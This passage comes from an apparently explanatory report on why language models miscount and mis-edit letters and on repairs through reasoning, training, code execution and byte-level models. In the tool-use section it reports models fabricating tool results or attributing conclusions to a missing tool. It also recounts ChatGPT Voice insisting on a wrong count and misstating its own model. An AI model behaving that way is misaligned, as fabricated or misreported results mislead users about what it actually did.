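English improved by 18 points, Korean by 7 and Chinese by 4. The trained 14-billion-parameter model overtook Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which averaged 16.0%, and Zhao and colleagues present the result as a success for targeted training. But the repair was modest in absolute terms. The trained model still miscounted the parts in two out of three words or characters, while OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, averaged 65.6% over the ten tasks and people averaged 89.2%. The training and test questions also came from the same generator, so the gains are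 weak evidence of improvement on tasks outside the benchmark.

### When later training hides the skill

Two hobbyists have published results for models they trained with nanochat. Each fine-tuned a model to chat and then used reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Nobody appears to have checked their figures independently.

| SpellingBee score | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning on math |
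|---|---|---|---|
| WillyGPT (1.68 billion parameters) | – | 99.6% | 18.4% |
| nanochat-d24 (1.38 billion) | 0.0% | 79.7% | 87.1% |

The rise from zero in *nanochat-d24* (2026) exaggerates how much spelling the model learned. Before fine-tuning, it also scored zero on the math problems, probably because it hadn't learned to answer questions in a chat. Since the worked answers end with a Python check, neither model's score shows how often the written count alone was right.

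In *WillyGPT*, Yates traced most of the other model's collapse to replies that ended too early rather than to forgetting. The model spelled 23 of 24 words correctly both before and after the math training, but the probability that it would end its reply where the answer should begin had risen from almost 0 to 0.999. When Yates blocked the end-of-reply token for roughly the first 80 tokens, the score returned to about 95% with no further training.

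The same kind of math training raised the other model's score by seven points, so the damage isn't inevitable. A developer should repeat the letter tests after every later stage of training. If the score falls, the developer should read some of the replies before adding more spelling data.

### Telling a procedure from memorized answers

Holding out test words is only the first safeguard. Each test below moves further from the training data in a different direction:

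| What is new in the test | What success would suggest | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The word, but not its tokens | Little, since the model may add up memorized counts | Conde and colleagues: errors on r fell to 0.74% |
| The word and its tokens | It uses spelling that it learned elsewhere | None in these studies |
| The letter | Its counting isn't tied to one letter | Training on r helped with m but hardly with a |
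| The length | It can continue the procedure beyond the lengths it practiced | None in these studies |
| The operation | It can use the letters for other purposes | Mixed: Xu and Ma's training often lowered scores on other tasks |
| The language | It has learned the operation apart from English spelling | Minixhofer and colleagues: EXECUTE rose by 14.1 points |

The tester should run every test before and after training, since the model may already have been good at some of them. When starting scores differ, as GPT-4o's did on the letters r, a and m, comparing the share of errors removed is fairer than comparing gains in points.

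When a test uses words containing tokens the model hasn't practiced on, the model should also spell each word. If it can't spell "parallel", a wrong count doesn't show that it memorized its training answers, because a correct counting procedure would also fail if given the wrong letters. If it spells the test words correctly but counts correctly only in words made from practiced tokens, it probably memorized the counts.

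Longer words need a different standard, because some loss of accuracy is normal. Suppose a model trained on worked answers for words of up to ten letters gets 95% of the ten-letter words right. If its errors are independent, it gets each line right with probability 0.95^(1/10), or about 99.5%. On sixteen-letter words, the same procedure should succeed about 92% of the time:

0.995^16 ≈ 0.92

A score near 92% would mean the procedure carries over to the longer words. A score of 30% would mean it depends on the word lengths in the training data, perhaps because the model has never had to write a line numbered 11. Adding longer words to the training data would probably raise the score, but the tester would then need even longer words to repeat the test.

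After training on counting, insertion is a good test of an untrained operation, because no list of counts contains a string such as "paralxlxelx" ("parallel" with an x inserted after each l). A model trained to give bare counts might fail only because it has learned to reply with a number, so the prompt should include a few solved insertions with other words.

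## Repair by running code

A model that can run code only has to write a short program, and separate software does the counting, whereas written reasoning and training both leave the counting to the model. Running code is the most accurate repair in published tests on letter tasks, although it depends on the model using the tool when it should.

### The procedure

1. The model writes a program that contains the word from the question.
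2. Software outside the model detects the program and runs it.
3. The software adds the program's output to the text that the model is continuing.
4. The model reads the output and writes its answer.

In Python, each operation on "parallel" takes one line:

```python
word = "parallel"
print(word.count("l"))   # 3
print(word[::-1])        # lellarap
print(word[2:5])         # ral, the third to fifth letters
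```

The last line is the easiest to get wrong. Python numbers letters from 0, and a slice stops before its second number, so a model that writes `word[3:5]` gets "al".

The same lines work on a string of 8,000 letters. One such line is enough for the extraction task that every model failed in Larni and colleagues' test, if the program can open the document as a file. Otherwise, the model has to copy the whole document into the program first.

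### Why copying a word is easier than spelling it

The model can write `word = "parallel"` by repeating the word from the question, without knowing how many l's it has. The tokenizer then looks up the text for each output token, so the program receives all eight letters.

The word copied into the code may use different tokens from the original, because it now follows a quotation mark instead of a space. The model therefore has to match different token sequences that spell the same word, but ordinary text contains many examples of such matches.

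The advantage disappears if the model types the letters one by one:

```python
letters = ["p", "a", "r", "a", "l", "e", "l"]
print(letters.count("l"))   # 2
```

This program runs without an error and counts its list correctly, but the model left out an l when it spelled the word.

### How it fails, and how each failure shows

A tester needs the record of what ran, because several of these failures can produce the same wrong answer:

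| Failure | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| No tool is available | No run, even if the reply includes code and a supposed output |
| The model doesn't use the tool | No program, only an answer in text |
| The program contains the model's own guess | `print(2)`, or letters typed one by one |
| The model copies the string wrongly | A string that differs from the one in the question |
| The program mishandles capitals or accents | The right string, but a count that leaves out "P" or "é" |
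| The model misreports the output | An output of 3 and an answer of 2 |

Models sometimes report a result even when the tool they need is missing. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether models that use tools refrain from acting when they should, describes a model that invented its results without calling any tool. In another case, the researchers removed the tool a task required. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o used other tools and presented their conclusions as if they came from the missing one, while five other models declined to do so.

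Copying errors are most likely when the string resembles a familiar word. If someone asks how many l's are in the misspelling "paralel" and the model writes "parallel" in its program, the program will count three instead of two. A model can also give a tool the wrong input entirely. In an example from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model needed the character counts of two files but ran the counting command on the name of their folder. It never obtained the counts, but its final decision happened to be right, so checking only the answer would have missed the error.

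Python treats "P" and "p" as different characters, so `"Parallel".count("p")` gives 0. The program that ChatGPT wrote for the author of *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* avoided this by converting the word to lowercase first. Accents are harder because a computer can store "é" either as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two versions of "café" look the same, but the first has no plain e and a length of 4, while the second has one e and a length of 5. This program handles both:

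```python
import unicodedata

word = unicodedata.normalize("NFC", "Café").lower()
print(word, len(word), word.count("e"))   # café 4 0
```

"NFC" joins each letter to its accent where a combined character exists. Replacing it with "NFD" separates them, so the é counts as an e. The user has to decide which count they want. Printing the word beside the count makes a copying error easier to notice. A developer can prevent most copying errors by having the application pass the user's text straight to the program.

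Misreporting can be hard to notice when the question asks for positions. A program that counts from 0 may print 4, 5 and 7 for the l's in "parallel". A model that repeats those numbers to someone who counts from 1 gives a wrong answer, since the positions should be 5, 6 and 8.

### Answering in text and answering by code

Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, tested both approaches on 14 tasks. One of them, called Letters, asks how many times a letter occurs in a long word and at which positions, so it is harder than counting alone. They ran each task more than 300 times. The models are all outdated now, but the comparison between methods is still useful:

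| Letters task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 4% | 7% | 24% | 2% |
| Told to answer in text | 44% | 78% | 71% | 9% |
| Told to answer with code | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Code Interpreter, free to choose | 70% | 87% | 89% | – |
| Code Interpreter, told to use code | 89% | 89% | 95% | – |

Code Interpreter is OpenAI's built-in tool for running programs. The instruction to answer in text probably helped because it also made the models reason. The paper prints an example of that prompt for another task, and it includes a request for step-by-step analysis. But no model given that instruction came close to the 100% that all four reached when told to write code. Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker open model, scored 1% with the question alone, 82% with code, and 95% when it analyzed the question before writing the program.

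The lower scores with Code Interpreter are harder to explain. GPT-4o mini used code for every question and still got 13% wrong. GPT-4o used it for 90% of questions, and on 6% of all questions it used code and still answered wrong. The paper gives no cause, but the procedures differed. When the researchers told a model to answer with code, they ran the program themselves and took its output as the answer. With Code Interpreter, the model also had to read the output and write a reply, so it could have misreported the result. The model may also have written worse programs.

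Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *CodeSteer*, repeated the Letters task with newly generated questions and added two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek R1, which answered without code. They also included tasks that edit strings:

| Method | Letters | Inserting characters | Deleting and modifying characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, question only | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, text with a chain of thought | 11% | 8% | 0% |
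| GPT-4o, chain of thought and then code | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| GPT-4o with Code Interpreter | 89% | 89% | 49% |
| GPT-4o with CodeSteer | 96% | 100% | 93% |
| o1 | 61% | 96% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 52% | 49% | 37% |

GPT-4o scored 71% on Letters in text in the first study and 11% in the second, so the new questions were probably much harder. Its score with code stayed at 100%. The last column shows the limit of simply asking for code. That task requires the model to apply a list of editing rules repeatedly until nothing changes, and a program that does this is much easier to get wrong than `word.count("l")`.

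CodeSteer is a small model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, that supervises a larger one. It recommends text or code, reviews the answer and can request another attempt, up to five rounds in all. One of its two checkers prompts the larger model to verify its answer with a program. The other scores how much real computation a program does, because models often write programs that just print a guessed answer. CodeSteer scored 96% on the Letters task without training on it, which shows that the supervision carried over to a new task. But the plain instruction to write code scored higher, and CodeSteer took an average of 64 seconds per question on a single graphics processor, so a developer who already knows that a question is about letters can just require code.

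### What makes a model choose code

Most people who ask about letters don't mention code, so the choice to run it is left to the model. In Chen and colleagues' 2024 study, GPT-4o with Code Interpreter correctly multiplied small numbers in text and very large ones with code. It made errors on numbers of intermediate size, often because it answered in text when the problem was too hard for that. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini switched to code at smaller numbers and got every multiplication right. A question about one short word may likewise seem easy enough to answer without code.

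Asking a model how confident it is doesn't reliably help it choose between text and code. In one test, each model rated its chances with each method and then picked one. On the Letters task, GPT-4o mini never picked code and scored 51%, although it scored 100% when told to use code. GPT-3.5 also never picked code and scored 5%. GPT-4o picked code 79% of the time and scored 93%.

Newer tests of more general tasks show similar problems. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tested 20 models on tasks that require outside tools, and 40.1% of the failed attempts by OpenAI's o3 Pro included no tool call. Models also call tools they don't need. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), the leading models called a tool about 20% of the time when none of the available tools was relevant. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that the same model could call tools too often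 in one setting and too rarely in another, so no single correction would fix both problems.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, looked for the cause inside six Qwen3 and Llama models. Their tasks involved calculation, factual recall and step-by-step procedures, and a task counted as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, a probe on the model's hidden states before the answer would rank them correctly 89% to 96% of the time.

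The researchers conclude that the models have information about when they need a tool but fail to act on it. The probe may instead have learned which kinds of task tend to be hard, since its training and test questions came from the same 15 kinds. Either way, using the probe to start each reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question" reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%.

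Prompts controlled tool use less precisely. Telling Qwen3 4B that tools were expensive also stopped it from making calls it needed, and each skipped call reduced accuracy about 2.5 times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to consider first whether it needed a tool lowered its accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it announced tool calls that it then failed to make. A developer who tells a model to use tools sparingly to save money may therefore bring back letter-counting errors.

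Training can improve a model's choice between reasoning in text and running code. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to mix the two on 107 tasks. The model's average on 37 other tasks rose from 44.1% to 72.4%, slightly above GPT-4o with Code Interpreter (70.9%). It also began checking its answers with a second program, which it had rarely done before.

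### ChatGPT Voice and "seventeen"

In September 2026, a video of ChatGPT's Voice mode showed that a product can have access to a better method and not use it. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) describes the exchange. A content creator known as Husk asked how many e's are in "seventeen", which has four. The assistant said three, and kept that answer even after it spelled the word correctly as "S-e-v-e-n-t-e-e-n" and Husk objected repeatedly.

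The assistant had also claimed to be running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee told Husk that Voice was using an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can delegate questions to more powerful models but hadn't done so this time. Husk asked why a user's objection didn't trigger delegation, and the employee called this a "good point".

The model spelled the word correctly, so the error was apparently in the counting. It may have counted the double e once, a common mistake, but one video isn't enough to confirm this. A one-line program would have returned 4. Delegating the task to a stronger model differs from running code, because the stronger model might also count in text, but both depend on the first model detecting that it needs help. This model didn't, even after the user had told it several times that it was wrong.

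### What code repairs

Running code is enough for someone who only needs the right number, but it doesn't change the model's parameters. If the tool is unavailable the next time someone asks how many l's are in "parallel", the model is as likely to miscount them as before. A high score with code shows that a model can recognize the task, copy the word, write a program and report its output, but it isn't evidence that the model can use the letters inside its tokens.

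Code can also show which part of a task is difficult for a model. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) used puzzles in which the model has to find the rule that changes one string of letters and apply it to another, using a shuffled alphabet. Solving them requires counting along the shuffled alphabet, which the model often did with code. The paper concludes that the models' difficulty with such puzzles came from counting rather than from analogical reasoning.

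Running code solves only part of some tasks. If someone asks for a paragraph without the letter e, a program can find every e in a draft, but the model still has to choose the words. The model can revise the draft and rerun the program until no e is left. A model with better access to the letters in its tokens would need fewer attempts.

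## Repair by changing what the model receives

Written reasoning, training and code leave the tokenizer unchanged, so the model still receives "parallel" as one or a few numbers. The other way to repair letter-level failures is to change the input, with options ranging from splitting a single word differently to removing subword tokens entirely.

| Change | What needs training | Letters in the input during use | Main cost |
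|---|---|---|---|
| Supply a word letter by letter | Nothing | Yes, one token each | A few extra tokens |
| Vary the splits during training | The model, from scratch or further | No | Slightly longer training text |
| Add letters to the token embeddings | The model, from scratch | Yes, blended into each embedding | Almost none |
| Replace tokens with bytes | The model, from scratch or by conversion | Yes, one byte each | More computation and slower output |

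### Feeding an existing model one letter at a time

Anyone running an open model can bypass the tokenizer for one word. The vocabulary normally includes every letter as a separate token, so these lines supply "parallel" as eight tokens and leave the rest of the question alone:

```python
# tok: the tokenizer of an open model such as Llama 3 or Qwen
before = tok.encode('How many times does l occur in "')
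word = tok.convert_tokens_to_ids(list("parallel"))
after = tok.encode('"?', add_special_tokens=False)
ids = before + word + after
```

This adds at most seven tokens and does not change the model. Users of closed models can only approximate it by typing spaces or commas between the letters.

The gains on letter tasks are small and uneven. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, single-character tokens raised Llama 3.1 8B's counting accuracy by 7 points but lowered its CUTE score by 15. Xu and Ma found no benefit.

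It is surprising that models cope with such input at all, since they rarely see ordinary words split this way in training. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, explain this by showing that the network puts the words back together. They gave three models multiple-choice questions as single characters, without word boundaries. These are the results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions:

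| Model | Accuracy with usual tokens | Accuracy with single characters | Words recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

To measure recovery, Yang and colleagues compared the hidden state at each character with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. They counted a token from the original text as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position. The last column gives the highest share of tokens recovered at any layer.

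They then tested whether the models use the recovered words. At the positions of a word's letters, they removed the part of the hidden state that points toward that word's token. Accuracy fell sharply when they started removing it in the early layers, but hardly changed when they started in the late layers. In another test, they stopped the letters of each token from attending to one another in the first five layers, and the models recovered fewer words.

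However, the recovery score doesn't predict which model family will be more robust. Qwen recovered barely half the words and lost 2.3 points, while Llama recovered more and lost 35.8. Yang and colleagues found a strong link between early recovery and robustness within a model family, but couldn't explain the differences between families.

Their questions depend on the meaning of words, so the model needs to turn letters into words. But counting the l's in "parallel" requires the letters themselves. The letters remain available at their own positions, but a network that mainly uses them to rebuild words may make little other use of them. This could explain why letter-by-letter input helps inconsistently, although the study didn't test letter tasks.

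### Varying the splits during training

*StochasTok*, a training method from 2025, tokenizes text as usual and then randomly splits some tokens into smaller ones from the same vocabulary. The model might receive " parallel" whole in one sentence and as " par" and "allel" in another, if the vocabulary has those pieces. Models already learn some spelling from inconsistent splits like these in ordinary text, and StochasTok creates them for every token that can be split.

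Small models trained this way became better at counting letters and finding strings inside words. Further training with random splits also improved existing models, so developers don't have to train a new model from scratch. Splitting one token in ten into two makes the training text only 10% longer. Kaushal and Mahowald found with their word embeddings that more splitting isn't always better.

After training, the tokenizer goes back to its usual splits and " parallel" is a single number again. The method therefore improves what the model has learned about spelling, without putting the letters in the input. It should help most with words the model misspells. A model that already spells "parallel" correctly but can't insert an x after each l probably needs a different method.

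### Adding the letters to the embeddings

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* keeps the tokenizer and changes the embedding table. Besides the usual row for each token, the model learns one list of numbers for each of the 256 possible bytes. The embedding of a token is then:

new embedding = (token embedding + letter embedding) ÷ 2

letter embedding = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₆) ÷ α

Here r₁ is the list for the token's first byte, r₂ the list for its second, and so on up to the sixteenth. The method ignores later bytes and pads shorter tokens. Before adding the lists, it rotates each one by an amount that depends on the byte's position. Without the rotation, "lap" and "pal" would have the same letter embedding. The constant α keeps the letter embedding about as large as the token embedding.

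In the largest model tested, each list has 1,536 numbers, so the bytes add 256 × 1,536 = 393,216 parameters to a model of 918 million, or 0.04%. Each token's letter embedding is fixed once training ends, so a developer could store the combined embeddings in an ordinary table, and the model would run as fast as before.

The researchers trained models with and without the change on identical text. They estimate that it improves general language modeling as much as 8% more computation would. On letter tasks, with three solved examples in the prompt, the largest model scored as follows:

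| Task | Questions | Usual embeddings | Letters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 2,450 | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 2,450 | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Reverse a word | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Counting accuracy more than doubled but was still very low, at 27.4%. If the questions asked about letters from the word itself, always answering "1" would probably do better. The model with the new embeddings also answered "3" for "strawberry" where the other model answered "2", but that is a single prompt.

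On the reversal task, both models wrote the word forwards, giving "wheat" instead of "taehw". The researchers conclude that the new embeddings help a model recognize and count letters but not manipulate them in sequence. A model can receive a word's letters and still lack a procedure for rearranging them, just as many models in CUTE could spell a word but not edit it.

However, because both models scored zero, the test can't show whether the added letters made reversal any easier. A model that reversed 3% of words correctly would still score zero on a 100-word test about one time in 20. These were also small models with no training in following instructions, and they may have just copied the word. Asking them to reverse "w h e a t", with the letters already separate, would have shown whether they could reverse anything at all.

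The new embeddings change only the input, so the model still has to build "taehw" from subword tokens. To choose the right ones, it must know how its output tokens are spelled, and the new embeddings don't provide that information.

Training on ordinary text may also do little to teach the model the order of letters, which reversal depends on. The model's prediction error was 2.912 without letter embeddings, 2.899 with letter embeddings but no rotation, and 2.897 with both. Most of the improvement on general text therefore came from information about which letters a token contains rather than their order.

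### How byte-level models stay affordable

A byte-level model receives "parallel" as eight inputs and also writes its answers one byte at a time. The drawback is that its sequences are longer. In the training text that Wang and colleagues used, an average subword token covers 4.56 bytes, so a byte-level model has to process more than four times as many positions as a subword model.

Most recent designs reduce the work by grouping bytes inside the network. Bolmo, the byte-level version of Olmo 3 that Minixhofer and colleagues built, does this in five steps:

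1. Each byte gets an embedding. Bolmo adds the old embedding of the longest subword token that ends at that byte.
2. A small layer adds information from earlier bytes.
3. A boundary predictor decides where each group of bytes, called a patch, ends.
4. The hidden state at the last byte of each patch goes through the large network taken from Olmo 3, which does most of the computation.
5. Bolmo adds the result back to the individual bytes, and four more small layers predict the next byte.

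If " parallel" forms one patch, the large network processes one position instead of nine. But the letters then share that position, much as they do in a subword token, and only the small layers before and after the large network handle them separately.

Wang and colleagues did not group bytes this way, so every layer of their models processes every byte. They made training more efficient instead. For the first 30% of training steps, the network received the average of four embeddings at each position and predicted the next four bytes together. They also added embeddings for strings of five to eight bytes, which give the network some information about longer pieces of text from the start.

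### The same practice with and without subword tokens

Wang and colleagues trained byte-level and subword models in five sizes, using the same basic design and the same collection of text. Before testing them on CUTE, they fine-tuned both kinds on the same mix of chat, knowledge questions, math and CUTE-style tasks. The scores therefore compare models that have all practiced. The table gives results for the largest pair, with 3 billion parameters each:

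| CUTE letter task | Subword, ordinary words | Subword, random strings | Byte-level, ordinary words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Joining | 82.0% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Containing (0% is chance) | 78.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Deleting | 41.1% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Replacing | 32.0% | 94.8% | 100.0% |
| Inserting | 31.5% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| Swapping | 18.0% | 89.5% | 100.0% |

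The subword model's overall CUTE average of 80.8% makes this gap look much smaller, because the average includes random strings and tasks that edit whole words. On the seven letter tasks with ordinary words, the model averaged only 52.1%.

The subword model had clearly learned how to insert a letter, since it succeeded on 95.1% of random strings. It had trouble only with ordinary words, which the tokenizer packs into longer tokens. Gaps in its spelling don't fully explain this. If the model could insert a letter into any word it could spell, as reliably as it did with random strings, its accuracy would be about

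0.818 × 0.951 = 0.78

Its actual score was 31.5%. Much of the gap must therefore come from difficulty using the letters in a direct answer, or difficulty writing an unfamiliar string in place of a familiar word. Having the model spell the word before editing it might close some of the gap.

The byte-level models had several other advantages over subword models of the same size. Each used about four times as many training tokens, and therefore more computation, and averaging the embeddings let it train on about 1.9 times as much text. But neither computation nor the amount of text can explain why the largest subword model did so much worse than the smallest byte-level model, which has 200 million parameters and inserted letters correctly 99.7% of the time. The largest subword model used about six times as much computation in its main training, by the paper's formula, and trained on about 20%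 more text.

It is unclear from the description of the fine-tuning whether the practice words included any of the test words. Any overlap should have helped both kinds of model, so it probably didn't cause the gap. Another difference is the extra embeddings for strings of bytes, but these provide information about whole chunks, which subword models already have.

This is strong evidence that subword tokens cause most of these editing failures, at least for direct answers from models of up to 3 billion parameters. Correlations between tokens and errors couldn't show causation. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of reading bytes from that of writing them, since the byte-level models do both.

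The CUTE results also don't show that subword tokens make the tasks impossible. The subword models' insertion score rose from 17.3% to 31.5% with model size, and larger models or more training on the task might raise it much further. CUTE doesn't test counting, so the results don't show that byte-level models are good at it. Shan and colleagues' small network counted poorly without written steps even though it received every character separately.

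### What grouping the bytes costs

Wang and colleagues' smallest byte-level model averaged 99% on CUTE, while the much larger Bolmo scored 78.6%. The two tests differ somewhat in tasks and scoring, but grouping bytes probably explains much of the gap. Edman and Fraser (2026) tested this in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* by training small English models that differ in which layers process individual bytes and which process one position per word.

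After general training, they gave each model one of two kinds of further training. One used only CUTE-style tasks, with 500 examples of each, to find the best score the design could reach. The other made these tasks 1% of a mix of ordinary text, which is closer to how a developer would train a general model. These are the results for models with 24 layers:

| Layers that process words instead of bytes | CUTE after letter tasks only | CUTE after 1% letter tasks | Training speed | Speed in use |
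|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 55.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12, mostly late | 91.7% | 51.2% | 1.51 | 1.45 |
| 18, spread through the network | 91.8% | 44.3% | 2.04 | 1.87 |
| 18, in the middle | 91.6% | 26.4% | 2.04 | 1.87 |
| 18, mostly early | 92.0% | 17.8% | 2.04 | 1.87 |
| Subword model, for comparison | 46.4% | 33.1% | 3.21 | 3.62 |

All the byte-level designs did far better than the subword model with enough practice, but two of them did worse than it with little practice, including the one Edman and Fraser consider closest to Bolmo. Even the model without grouped layers fell from 97.5% to 55.8%, so a model that receives every letter separately still needs practice.

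In a test on 12-layer models, success on letter tasks depended mainly on whether attention worked on individual bytes. A model whose ten middle layers processed only words scored zero on CUTE, even after training on letter tasks alone. The score rose to 64.0% when attention in those layers worked on bytes, but only to 1.4% when just the feed-forward step did. This makes sense because, to swap two letters, attention has to bring information about one to the position of the other, which is hard when they share a position.

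Some grouping of bytes may do little harm if it happens in late enough layers. Wang and colleagues took a trained byte-level model with 28 layers and made seven of the last eight work on groups of about four bytes. Without retraining, its scores stayed close to the original model's, including on CUTE. They also found that when the model copied text, its middle layers drew mostly on positions near the ends of words. The model had apparently learned to collect information about each word there, which resembles the word recovery that Yang and colleagues observed in subword models.

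The models in both studies are small, and Edman and Fraser's have at most about 400 million parameters. Edman and Fraser expect similar results in other languages with Latin letters, but not necessarily in Chinese, which has shorter words and far more characters.

### Converting a finished subword model

Training a competitive model from scratch is expensive, so Minixhofer and colleagues converted an existing model, Olmo 3. They kept its large network and replaced the parts that read and write tokens.

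In the first stage, they froze the large network and trained the new parts to imitate the old ones, using 9.8 billion tokens of text:

- The boundary predictor learned to end patches where the old tokenizer ended tokens, and soon placed more than 99% of the boundaries correctly.
- The input layers learned to produce a hidden state for each patch that had nearly the same effect on the large network as the old token embedding. The researchers compared the two after four layers of that network.
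- The output layers learned to give each patch the same probability that Olmo 3 gave the matching token.

Copying the old boundaries requires some information about what comes next. The tokenizer ends a token after "Wor" in "Hello Wor!" but not in "Hello World!", even though the text up to that point is identical. Bolmo's boundary predictor therefore looks one byte ahead when it reads a prompt. When Bolmo generates text, the next byte doesn't exist yet, so it predicts each byte together with whether a patch ends there.

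In the second stage, the researchers trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number typically used to train a model from scratch. This let the large network adapt to the new input.

A smaller conversion, based on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, shows why the second stage matters. The original model scored 27.5% on CUTE. After the first stage, a version with Bolmo's design read and wrote bytes but scored only 28.8%. The finished Bolmo 1B scored 60.0%. A small change after the first stage is expected, because that stage trains the new parts to behave like the old ones. The large gain came only in the second stage, when the whole network could learn from text that included letter tasks.

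In the 7-billion-parameter model, most of the improvement came from the letter tasks. Edman and Fraser's results suggest that converted models would improve more if more of their layers worked on individual bytes, but they note that this may require a new conversion method.

Bolmo writes about 125 bytes per second, compared with about 150 for Olmo 3. Bolmo takes about 1 second to read a 72,000-byte prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for Olmo 3. Longer patches would make Bolmo faster, and it overtakes Olmo 3 at about 6.6 bytes per patch, though with some loss of quality.

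A converted model can also reuse some of the original's later training. Minixhofer and colleagues took the changes that instruction training had made to Olmo 3's large network and added them to Bolmo's. Without further training, Bolmo's score on a test of following instructions rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the instruction-trained Olmo 3's. They found that this doesn't work for every model.

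### Why most deployed models still use subword tokens

In December 2025, Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in their Bolmo paper that all the leading language models still used subword tokens. They suggest this is mainly because researchers typically develop byte-level models by training one from scratch and comparing it with a subword model trained the same way. Meanwhile, the companies behind the leading subword models keep improving their data, designs and later training, and a byte-level project can't keep up without a similar investment. Minixhofer and colleagues therefore propose converting existing subword models into byte-level ones.

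Computation is another reason. Wang and colleagues' byte-level models predicted general text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but worse than subword models trained with the same computation. A company with a fixed training budget would therefore get a better general model from subword tokens. In Edman and Fraser's test, the subword model ran 3.6 times as fast as the model that processed every byte in every layer.

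The difference in speed could shrink because many bytes are easy to predict, such as the last few letters of a long word. A small model can propose several of these bytes for the large model to check together. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, this let the large byte-level model accept about 9.5 bytes per pass, the same as the subword model. But they didn't measure running times, and the method wouldn't reduce the compute needed for training.

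Minixhofer and colleagues measured Bolmo's speed with one request at a time. Commercial services process many requests together, which is harder when the same number of patches can contain different numbers of bytes. They leave this problem to future work.

Developers can also fix the few requests that depend on letters more easily by having the model write out its reasoning or use code, since both work with existing tokenizers.

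## Checking a claim that the failure is fixed

On 28 April 2026, OpenAI's official ChatGPT account on X posted a screenshot of ChatGPT correctly counting three r's in "strawberry". The only accompanying text was *at long last* (ChatGPT, 2026), with no mention of the model, setting or method.

A user soon replied with a screenshot in which ChatGPT found one r in "cranberry", which has three. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026), the site's AI editor then tried both words on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released five days before the post. The model counted three r's in "strawberry" and two in "cranberry", and replied that it had miscounted when he questioned it.

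### What the cranberry answers show

These replies show that ChatGPT could still miscount a common word on the day of the announcement. TechRadar suggests that OpenAI may have hard-coded the answer for specific cases. Phonandroid's *ChatGPT sait enfin combien il y a de “r” dans le mot “fraise”* draws a similar conclusion from the user's screenshot. Nobody outside OpenAI has shown that this happened, and several other causes could produce the same pair of answers:

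| Possible cause | What a tester could check |
|---|---|
| Separate software recognizes the question and returns a stored reply | Whether the wording of the reply varies when the question stays the same |
| ChatGPT's hidden instructions contain the answer | Whether the same model still answers correctly without those instructions |
| OpenAI trained the model on this question | Whether it does better on "strawberry" than on many similar words |
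| The model learned the answer from the many web pages that discuss it | The same comparison, which can't separate this cause from the previous one |
| The model sometimes miscounts both words | How often it gets each word right over 20 or more attempts |
| The two replies came from different models or settings | The model and thinking setting behind each reply |

If a model is asked once to count the r's in each word and gets "strawberry" right but "cranberry" wrong, chance alone is a reasonable explanation. A model that counts correctly 70% of the time on either word will produce this result in 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, of such pairs.

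People also had many opportunities to find an error. The post had 837 replies within two days. If 84 of the people replying had each tried one new word, a model that was right 98% of the time would still have made at least one mistake with a probability of

1 − 0.98^84 = 0.82

A better way to check for a remembered answer is to misspell "strawberry". "Strawbery" has two r's and "strawberrry" has four, so a model that repeatedly answers "3" for both is probably repeating what it learned about the correctly spelled word or silently correcting the spelling. This test can't show whether OpenAI added the answer on purpose.

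### Google's AI Overviews in May 2026

A month later, Google had the same kind of trouble with AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. TechCrunch reported the errors on 27 May, according to Digital Today, and other outlets added examples. The examples below come from PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'*, Shrivastava's *Google AI Overviews draws criticism after failing to spell basic words*, Financial Express' *Why Google’s AI cannot spell ‘Google’* and the Shopifreaks newsletter item *Google’s new AI Mode in Search is failing basic spelling tests* (2026).

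| Word | Letter | Count given | Correct count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | p | 2 | 0 | PC Gamer |
| enigmatic | r | 1 | 0 | PC Gamer |
| poop | r | 1 | 0 | Shrivastava |
| Gemini | t | 2 | 0 | Financial Express |
| journalism | d | 2 | 0 | Financial Express |
| kangaroo | p | 3 | 0 | Shopifreaks |
| magnificently | o | 2 | 0 | Shopifreaks |
| Google | l | 2 | 1 | Shopifreaks |

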